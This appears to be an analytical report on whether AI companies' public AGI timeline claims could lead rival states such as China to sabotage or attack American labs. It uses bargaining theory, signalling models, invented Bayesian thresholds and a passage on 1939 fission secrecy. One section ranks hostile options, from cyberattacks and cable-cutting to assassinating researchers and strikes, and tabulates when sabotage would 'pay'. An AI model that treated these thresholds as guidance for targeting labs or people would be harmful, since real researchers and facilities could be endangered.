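# Do AI companies' public AGI forecasts invite preventive action by rival states?

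## When it pays a state to act before a rival grows stronger

Preventive action is a step that one state takes to stop or delay a rival's future gain in power, such as Israel's bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981. Political scientists built the theory around armies, railways and nuclear programmes, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. They do so because leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI models ("labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) say publicly that machines more capable than people are at most a few years away. A rival government, above all China's, might believe them.

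Suppose the chief executive of an American lab tells an interviewer that superintelligence will arrive within two years, and an official in Beijing has to advise the leadership on how to respond. The executive may be right, mistaken, or mainly trying to impress investors. Doing nothing about a correct forecast may soon leave China facing a United States that it cannot resist, but a drastic response to a wrong one would cause harm for no benefit. The official could recommend ignoring the interview, spending more on Chinese labs, sending spies, or wrecking the American project.

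### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, which is close to the definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the system can improve itself without human help, because this property leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and new military power soon afterwards. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, defines it as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain.

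A timeline claim is a public statement about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. An official assessing one needs to know which definition the speaker is using. A lab could reach AGI in Burdette and Demelash's sense without shifting the military balance much for years, while a machine that meets Mueller's definition might shift it a great deal quickly.

Preventive action differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike. According to Jack Levy's *Preventive War* (2011), a state that pre-empts does not want war but feels it has no choice, while a state that acts preventively chooses to fight now rather than risk a worse fight later. A lab about to finish training a model is not about to strike anyone, so an attack on it would be preventive, however urgent it felt to the attacker. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal,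 but merely preventive war usually is not.

### The range of countermeasures

Governments worried about a rival's technology rarely begin with military attack. The mildest countermeasure is to build the technology themselves. Limits on exports or investment go further by denying the rival chips, materials or money. Spying gives a state some of the rival's results. Diplomacy ranges from proposing a treaty to issuing an ultimatum. A state can also damage the rival's project, either through covert sabotage, which hides who did it, or through open attack. Only sabotage and open attack count as preventive action in this report. Levy is stricter and reserves "preventive war" for military force, though he observes that covert action, rearmament and alliances can serve the same aim.

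Each of the last two steps covers a wide range of actions. Delaney ranks the hostile acts that China might take against American AI, starting with cyberattacks on data centres and on training runs (the long computations that produce a model). Next come unattributed sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, then repeated assassinations of leading researchers, then missile strikes on data centres and power grids. The ranking ends with nuclear strikes, the last of which are high-altitude detonations whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply from the first of these acts to the last.

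The order of severity is rough, and one step can interfere with another. A government that is stealing a lab's work has a reason to leave the lab intact. Mueller raises this possibility for China, which might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, copy their work, and count on putting it to use faster. Milder steps can also cost more over time than severe ones. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a state may prefer to go to war when deterring a rival indefinitely would cost more than it expects to lose by fighting once to remove the threat.

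### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value. Two governments could in principle agree beforehand on a division of territory or influence similar to the one a war would bring about, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so. One reason is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reasons to bluff about both. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because no authority above states could enforce the promise.

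In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in each of many periods. In every period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, p₂, from the second period on. It will therefore demand more in the second period, up to the most the declining state would accept rather than fight.

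Both governments expect the shift in power. The rising state would like to promise moderation, since a war now would hurt it too, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise once it is stronger. The most it can do is concede everything at stake in the first period, while it is still weak. If the declining state values that one period of concessions less than a war at today's better odds, it attacks. Fearon's condition for this attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where c is the declining state's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period relative to the present one.

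In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of whatever the states are dividing. Suppose that share is a fifth, and both states care so much about the long run that the short period before the shift hardly matters. Today the rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 and the declining state with probability 0.6. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total.

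If the rising state's chance of victory will climb to 0.6, it could secure 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by fighting later. It will therefore settle for no less, which leaves at most 0.52 for the declining state. That is more than the 0.48 the declining state would get by fighting now, so it waits. If the chance will climb to 0.7, the rising state could secure 0.56, which leaves at most 0.44, and the declining state does better by fighting now. With these invented figures, fighting now is better if the rising state's chance of victory will increase by more than 0.25.

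The declining state in this account "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it, once its rival is stronger. It does not expect an invasion, and it need not think the rival wicked or be unsure of its intentions. The official in Beijing could be certain that Washington will never attack China and still dread the terms on trade, Taiwan or technology that a much stronger United States could set.

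The danger of a shift in power depends on its size, its speed and how long leaders expect it to last. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift within a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. A slow shift gives the rising state many periods in which to make concessions while it is still weak, whereas a fast one gives it perhaps a single period, which may not be enough. Levy adds that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to rearm, find allies or reach an understanding. He also stresses expected duration. British leaders in the mid-1930s believed that Germany's advantage would pass, and Levy regards this belief as the critical factor in their policy of appeasement.

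The more confident forecasters of superintelligence describe a shift in power that would be large, fast and lasting. In Delaney's account, once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead might widen quickly. The leader could then hinder its rivals' AI projects and build up a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on the others. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had that advantage. He considers building American AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would limit itself that much. Fearon made a related point earlier, that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength because doing so may avert an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", under which a power that won territory let others make matching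 gains, as an example of this.

Others doubt that AGI would shift power as much or as quickly as the forecasts suggest, which would weaken the case for attacking. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, so its owner would gain only limited leverage over a country like China. Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and expects armies and economies to take more than a few years after that to absorb it. Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low.

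Historical cases also suggest that the commitment problem explains only part of why states go to war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to leave Austria alone in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon concludes that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but that the war had other causes as well. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. He also points to declining states that did not attack their rising rivals, including Britain when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

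### When nobody can be sure that the rival is arming

In the models of Fearon and Powell, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth, and everyone foresees the shift. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) observe that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military strength. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. A state that can hide the investment may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, its adversaries may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

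Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming. They illustrate the theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

AI development is only partly visible. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are training or how well the training is going. The theory is also harder to apply to AI because its deterrent works on a government that decides whether to arm, whereas in the United States, as Delaney points out, many private companies make the key decisions about AI. A foreign threat would have to influence those companies through the US government or frighten them directly.

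More knowledge does not guarantee peace either. Powell recalls that Britain in the 1930s was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted and made repeated concessions to satisfy him. War came as that uncertainty faded and British leaders grew confident that they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. A rival that learned for certain that an American lab was close to superintelligence might become calmer, or might conclude that it could wait no longer.

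### An illustrative threshold

A rough calculation shows how the official's belief, the odds of success and the costs fit together. Let b be the probability, in the official's judgement, that the rival is close to a decisive advantage. Let a be the chance that action would stop it, L the loss to the official's own state if the rival succeeds, and K the expected cost of acting, including retaliation. Acting prevents an expected loss of b × a × L, so it pays when

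b × a × L > K, or equivalently when b > K / (a × L).

All the figures below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. L is 100 in the first four rows. In the last two, action only delays the rival and so saves a fifth of the loss, so those rows use 20 instead of 100.

| Action | a | Loss at stake | K | Pays when b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.3 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
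| Covert sabotage with less effect | 0.1 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Open attack, heavy retaliation expected | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | never |
| Open attack that only delays the rival | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | never |
| Covert sabotage that only delays the rival | 0.3 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, an official who puts b at 0.2 would favour sabotage and reject open attack. A timeline claim that raised b from 0.1 to 0.15 would tip the decision in favour of sabotage but would not change the decision on open attack. The analysis below therefore concentrates on low-risk, deniable steps. Mueller notes that a state that expects its attack to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, but he adds that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. In the third row, where sabotage works only one time in ten, justifying it takes a higher b than justifying open attack does.

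"Never" in the table means that even certainty about the rival would not justify the attack. Nuclear retaliation could easily put an open strike in that category. A quick recovery by the target could too, because a gain that lasts only a few years may not be worth the risk. Levy gives weight to this possibility.

The calculation is crude. It compares acting with doing nothing, although the official has milder options. For example, if a strong Chinese programme would keep China close behind and cut the loss from 100 to 40, the threshold for open attack would rise from 0.33 to 0.83. The calculation also leaves out bargaining. The two governments might agree to slow down together if each could check on the other, or one might threaten sabotage to get such an agreement and never carry it out. Finally, the calculation covers a single choice by one official, although the other side can respond.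 *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) is more realistic because it models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China.

Some costs are hard to put into K. Levy mentions that a preventive strike might deter third states from arming or push them to arm, but nobody has established when each happens. Domestic politics can favor either attacking or waiting. An elected leader suffers the political damage of an attack at once, but can leave the problem to a successor by waiting. Psychologists find that people take larger risks when they expect to lose something they have, which would make a declining state more willing to attack than its interests warrant.

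An official who waits six months may learn whether the forecast was sound, but by then the project may be harder to stop. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a modelling paper on shocks to the balance of power, drops the usual assumption that states know in advance how power will shift. Instead, it has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. In that model, the commitment problem still causes war, but less often than older models predict.

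The largest weakness is b. If an official follows the rule with a well-judged b of 0.12, 88 of every 100 acts of sabotage they approve will be against a rival that is not close to a decisive advantage. Under the rule, those mistakes are acceptable because the loss in the other 12 cases is so great. If b is badly judged because the official has mistaken a sales pitch for a technical assessment, the sabotage may not be justified even on the official's own terms. Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about the rate of progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than the actual rate.

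## When a company's forecast is believable to a rival

The official in Beijing needs to estimate b, the probability that an American lab is close to a decisive advantage, and the executive's interview is one of the few sources available. How much the interview should change that estimate depends on what the executive would have said if AGI were still far away. If the executive would have said the same thing, the interview is worthless as evidence, however sincere it sounds. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for half a century. It arises whenever one party has information that another wants and has a reason to distort it.

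### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Suppose a poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker 2. Each unit of education costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5, and makes neither more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A good worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only good workers therefore study, so the employer is right to treat 1.5 units of education as evidence of a good worker. The same result holds for any cut-off between 1 and 2 units.

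The diploma is informative because it is harder for less productive workers to earn. If it were equally hard for both groups, Spence points out, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. So an official judging a lab's claim or investment has to ask whether it would have been harder for a lab nowhere near AGI to make, not just whether it was expensive.

A false statement is usually as easy to make as a true one, so economists call such statements cheap talk. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) include a case in which these statements convey no information because the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the facts are. An executive who always wants investors to expect AGI soon is in that position.

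A forecast can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band contains the truth. Suppose a lab's closeness to AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lab wants listeners to place it 0.1 higher than it really is. The lab can then credibly choose between two messages, "far" and "near", with the dividing line at 0.3. A lab at exactly that point wants listeners to guess 0.4, which is equally far from the guesses that the two messages produce, 0.15 and 0.65. "Near" covers 70 percent of the scale, so the listener learns little from it. If the lab wanted to add 0.25 or more, no message would be believable. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under their assumptions, the listener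 does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its signals credible. A leader can tie their hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. Governments use both methods to show what they intend to do, whereas a lab's timeline claim is a prediction. A lab that misses its date has not broken a promise, so its forecast only loosely resembles tying hands.

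In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a survey of his work, a state can send signals "on the cheap", while indices would take too many resources to fake or are too much a part of the state's make-up. Spence borrowed the word "index" for traits that job applicants cannot change, such as age. For AI, the best index is a working model that the rival state's own engineers can test.

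### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to follow through. It sorts these signals into four kinds, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

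| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it backs down | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover them | Investment in models that people can interpret |

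Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. For the first three kinds in the table, a high cost made a signal more credible, but a low cost did not. Reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. If officials react as Quek's participants did, a lab that risks only some mockery for a wrong forecast gains little credibility from taking that risk.

One of the CSET case studies, on private companies, describes how Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. It treats the delay as an installment cost that showed a willingness to avoid a frantic race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI. The delay is good evidence of restraint at the time, but a foreign official could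 also conclude from it that a lab may have a finished model well before the public sees it.

CSET warns that companies send some signals unintentionally, and that officials who don't know the technology may misread them. It adds that a message becomes more credible when government and company leaders both send it. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that psychological biases and organisational interests affect which indicators observers find credible, and expects political leaders and intelligence agencies within the same government to differ. For example, a Chinese leader might focus on a striking interview, while intelligence analysts focus on how many chips a company has.

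### What a wrong forecast costs a lab

An American executive who forecasts AGI within two years is usually trying to convince investors that the prize is large, recruits that the work is historic, customers that they should sign up now, and regulators that they need to act quickly and should consult the company. The executive rarely has Beijing in mind, and the lab can get all of these benefits even if the forecast is wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, describes the labs' warnings as a routine of "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, and thinks they have repeated it for seven years. He may be too cynical about the labs' motives, but a rival can discount their forecasts without knowing what those motives are.

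Executives' reputations give a rival some reason to take the forecasts more seriously. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants enter the market too seldom to build one, but he noted that people who return often may gain from reporting accurately. Lab executives speak in public often, so they may have this incentive. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that the S-1, the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk. But the rewards of a bold forecast come years before the embarrassment of missing it. Hedged wording also softens that embarrassment, since a forecaster who gave an event a 50 percent chance has not obviously erred if it doesn't happen.

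Securities law penalizes companies for lying to investors, though an honest forecast that turns out wrong does not by itself make a company liable. Anthropic's S-1 is still better evidence than an interview. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the industry, concludes that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. By his account, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A rival state's official can infer that Anthropic was willing to present this plan to investors and their lawyers. The filing's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because companies get into trouble for omitting risks but seldom for listing too many. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing understates the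 danger.

Staff could expose a false claim, and the threat of that might keep executives honest. In September 2026 the whistleblower Jacob Coxon instead agreed with Amodei that something frightening could happen within months (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). Because Coxon was willing to embarrass the industry, his agreement makes Amodei's forecast somewhat more believable, but less so than an outsider's would, since people who work on AI share many of the same assumptions. Frightening abilities are also not the same as AGI. Staff who disagree about dates have little reason to object publicly. Late in 2025, someone who had written a detailed critique of Anthropic's forecast knew of nobody at the company except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected AGI so soon, yet no public revolt had followed.

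The risk of provoking a foreign government doesn't make a lab's AGI forecast more believable. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2024) shows that a threat can be informative even if making it requires no direct sacrifice, because it may damage the wider relationship between two states, and a state that cares little about the issue would not take that risk. A forecast may also carry a risk, since it might invite sabotage, but a lab far from AGI has little worth sabotaging, while a lab on the verge of it could lose everything. If labs worried about foreign attack when they spoke, those closest to AGI would therefore have the most reason to keep quiet.

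### Evidence that is harder to fake

Financial commitments are the obvious evidence for a rival to check. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, so in Quek's terms most of the cost is in installments not yet due. Quek cautions that a sender may not pay every installment, so the receiver has to guess how many it will pay.

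A larger difficulty is that data centres earn money from ordinary customers. A company that expected strong demand for AI but no AGI before 2045 might build many of the same data centres. The spending is therefore evidence that a lab expects a big market, but a poor guide to the date of AGI.

The official should still watch data centre construction. Slantchev (2005) observed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops both costs money and makes victory more likely, and that this combination makes bluffing possible, whereas models with only one of the effects rule it out. Building data centres similarly costs money and increases what a lab can do, whether or not its executives believe their own forecasts.

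A company's models are better evidence than its statements, because engineers can measure what the models do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and companies, as proof that AI models have become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A rival can examine that claim without trusting him, by studying the software flaws such a model finds. But a model shows what a lab can do now, not whether it will do what it forecasts. If the lab keeps some models to itself, outsiders can estimate only the minimum it can do.

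A rival can also judge a forecast by how executives behave in private, and Chinese readers have plenty of information about that. In August 2026 the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) published *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a long profile of Amodei by the American outlet The Information. It describes him turning down an investor-friendly publicity campaign because he saw the issue as closer to one of human survival, and asking Anthropic's economists to model what the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, would do to American output and unemployment. He had once refused to travel to China for fear of kidnapping.

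Someone who was only making a sales pitch would not behave this way. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong. According to the same profile, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, his safety team feared that GPT-3, a language model the company had not yet started training, might reach AGI. The worry helped delay a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was not AGI.

### Updating the official's belief

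Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose the official starts with b = 0.10. A lab close to a decisive advantage would make a bold timeline claim with probability 0.9, and a lab not close to one would make it with probability 0.6, because investors like to hear it. These figures are invented, as are the thresholds they will be compared with.

Now picture 1,000 situations like the official's. In 100 of them the lab is close, and it makes the claim in 90. In the other 900 it is not close, and it makes the claim in 540. The official hears the claim 630 times in all, and it comes from a lab that is close in 90 of them:

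P(close | claim) = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14.

Harder evidence, such as a tested model with startling abilities, might turn up with probability 0.6 if the lab is close and 0.1 if it is not. Then

P(close | evidence) = (0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40.

The evidence changes the official's estimate much more than the claim does, even though a lab that is close is less likely to produce the evidence than to make the claim. The change depends on how much more likely a lab is to send each signal if it is close than if it is not, a ratio of 1.5 for the claim and 6 for the evidence. In the earlier illustration, covert sabotage was worthwhile when b was above 0.12 and open attack when it was above 0.33.

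| What the official observes | Probability if close | Probability if not close | New b | Above 0.12 (sabotage)? | Above 0.33 (open attack)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 | Yes | No |
| Timeline claim, from an industry that makes it more freely | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | No | No |
| No timeline claim | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | No | No |
| Harder evidence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |

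The claim alone is just enough to justify sabotage, even though six out of seven labs that make it are not close to AGI. If labs that are not close would make the claim more than about 73 percent of the time, it no longer raises b to the required 0.12. The more often executives at such labs predict AGI, the less these predictions should alarm an official who knows how often they do it.

Officials could easily make the mistake of counting the same information more than once. If four labs made the claim and an official treated them as independent sources, the official's belief would rise to 0.36, past the threshold for open attack. But labs read the same research, compete for the same investors and copy each other's language, so the second, third and fourth claims add much less evidence than the first.

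### Anthropic's forecast of March 2025

The most explicit forecast from any lab shows how hard it is to find the right numbers. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) answered a White House Office of Science and Technology Policy request for advice on an AI action plan. It predicted "powerful AI", its preferred term for something close to AGI. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

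Anthropic's statements differ on the date and on how firm it is. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic was firmer in a web post about the submission, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. A reader could take these sentences to mean anything from a one-in-four chance to a better-than-even one. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts this kind of vagueness from a speaker with an interest in the answer.

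Anthropic had such an interest, since it was asking for tighter limits on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and wider use of AI across the federal government. The White House adopted several of these proposals, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* Anthropic noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. These requests do not show that the forecast was insincere, since a company would ask for much the same things if it believed its forecast.

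*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. It interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most remote scientific and office work. The forecast would fail if AI systems plainly could do none of this by the start of July 2027. The author assumed Anthropic meant that the forecast had about a 50 percent chance of coming true, but put the chance at around 6 percent.

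Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026, so the author worked out what its forecast would require. By June 2026, AI would need to make a lab's research engineers almost three times as productive and usually succeed at tasks that take an engineer two weeks. By September it would need to succeed at tasks that take many months, and by December it would need to do all research engineering. The existing trend was much slower. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, and its trend implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026. The author also doubted that automated engineering would lead straight to powerful AI, because even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster.

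By December 2026, AI progress had exceeded the trend but fallen short of the milestones. METR reported in November that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. Redwood Research had suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on real work inside a lab, which gives 13 or 14 hours, while the milestones called for months. Labs may have better models that they have not released. According to the critique, an outcome between the trend and the milestones should lead sceptics to expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic to expect it later.

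Amodei's dates have slipped somewhat. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January 2026 that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought powerful AI was likely if the established trends in computing power and ability continued for "a year or two longer", which would put it between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His original forecast could still come true and can't fairly be called wrong before mid-2027.

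A one-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who had bet on the date, but much less to a government planning for the next decade. The Redwood author is sceptical about 2027 but thinks AI at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI is more likely than not within ten years. Intermediate milestones from Anthropic would have helped the official in Beijing as much as the critics. A lab that says what its models will do in six months can be proved wrong in six months, which makes a false forecast riskier. Amodei once made such a forecast, predicting in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. The Redwood author judged that this had not happened on time, and a careful rival would have trusted Amodei's dates less as a result.

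### When, how powerful, and for what

Redwood's 6 percent and Anthropic's supposed 50 percent are probabilities that powerful AI will arrive, so the official can't compare them directly with the illustrative thresholds, which apply to b, the probability that a rival is close to a decisive advantage. The 6 percent is below both thresholds and the 50 percent is above both. If the official thinks powerful AI has an even chance of bringing such an advantage, the 50 percent becomes 25, which would justify sabotage but not open attack, and the 6 percent becomes 3.

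A forecast of when AGI will arrive can also imply how powerful it will be and what the leader will do with it. People who agree on the timing often disagree on the rest. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else. The extinction camp expects people to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. The last camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the international order.

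A forecast of superintelligence in 2028 would give a Chinese official from the first camp a reason to stop the American project. An official from the second camp would want to stop every such project, including China's, and might prefer a treaty. An official from the third camp would mostly worry about exports and jobs.

Anthropic sent all three messages in its submission. Besides giving the dates and the comparison with Nobel laureates, it described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It recommended export controls under a heading about widening the American lead, and closed with the hope of "ensuring that America remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". Semafor put the last message in its headline, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, and reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as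 the following year.

The message about purpose changes L, the loss that the official's own state would suffer if the rival succeeded, but not b. Changing L moves the thresholds. Suppose talk of dominance persuades the official that the loss would be 200 instead of 100. The threshold for sabotage halves to 0.06, and the threshold for open attack falls to 0.17, only slightly above the b of 0.14 that a timeline claim alone produces. If the official instead came to believe that the United States would share the benefits and leave China's government alone, L might be 50. Sabotage would then require a b above 0.24, so the same timeline claim would justify neither sabotage nor open attack. Softer language alone is unlikely to persuade the official of this, because promises about the use of a future lead can also be made without any intention of keeping them, and Beijing could still infer from the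 export controls Anthropic requested that the lead was meant to be over China.

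## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942: published results and telling silence

In April 1939 three physicists in Paris published a measurement suggesting that uranium could release enormous amounts of energy. That same month, scientists in Germany wrote to their army and education ministry about uranium's potential. The Paris group worked at a college, not for the French military, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had tried to stop them from publishing. Three years later a young Soviet physicist warned Stalin about a foreign bomb project, partly because Western journals had stopped printing work on uranium.

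### The chain reaction

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, could break up uranium. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) explained that the nucleus was splitting in two and releasing energy, a process now called fission. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) pointed out that physicists expected the two fragments to throw off some neutrons, because they contain too many for their size. Those neutrons might split more nuclei, which would release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

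The chain reaction continues only if each fission causes at least one more. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of the neutrons split another nucleus. If each fission releases two neutrons, it causes 0.8 further fissions and the reaction dies out. If each releases 3.5, it causes 1.4, and after ten rounds there are 29 times as many fissions as at the start. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University in New York estimated about two neutrons per fission, and the Paris group between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the Paris estimate, which alarmed people, was too high.

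### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since the mid-1930s, when he persuaded the British government to keep one of his patents secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, about bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter was much more tentative. In it, Szilard wrote that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would cable if they decided anything.

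No cable came for weeks. The French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the participants' papers and interviews. In March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, without yet saying how many.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. Enrico Fermi, the most eminent of them, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers because he was outvoted. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to publish. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical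 Review*, the main American physics journal.

Joliot and his colleagues replied on 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission in February. They had misunderstood the report, which concerned a small number of delayed neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot answered that he favored publishing immediately. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. He added that newspapers had already explained the consequences clearly.

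Weart gives further reasons. The French doubted that others would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and Fermi had written to them in February without mentioning secrecy. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. An AI lab that kept quiet while its competitors talked to investors would have much the same trouble raising money.

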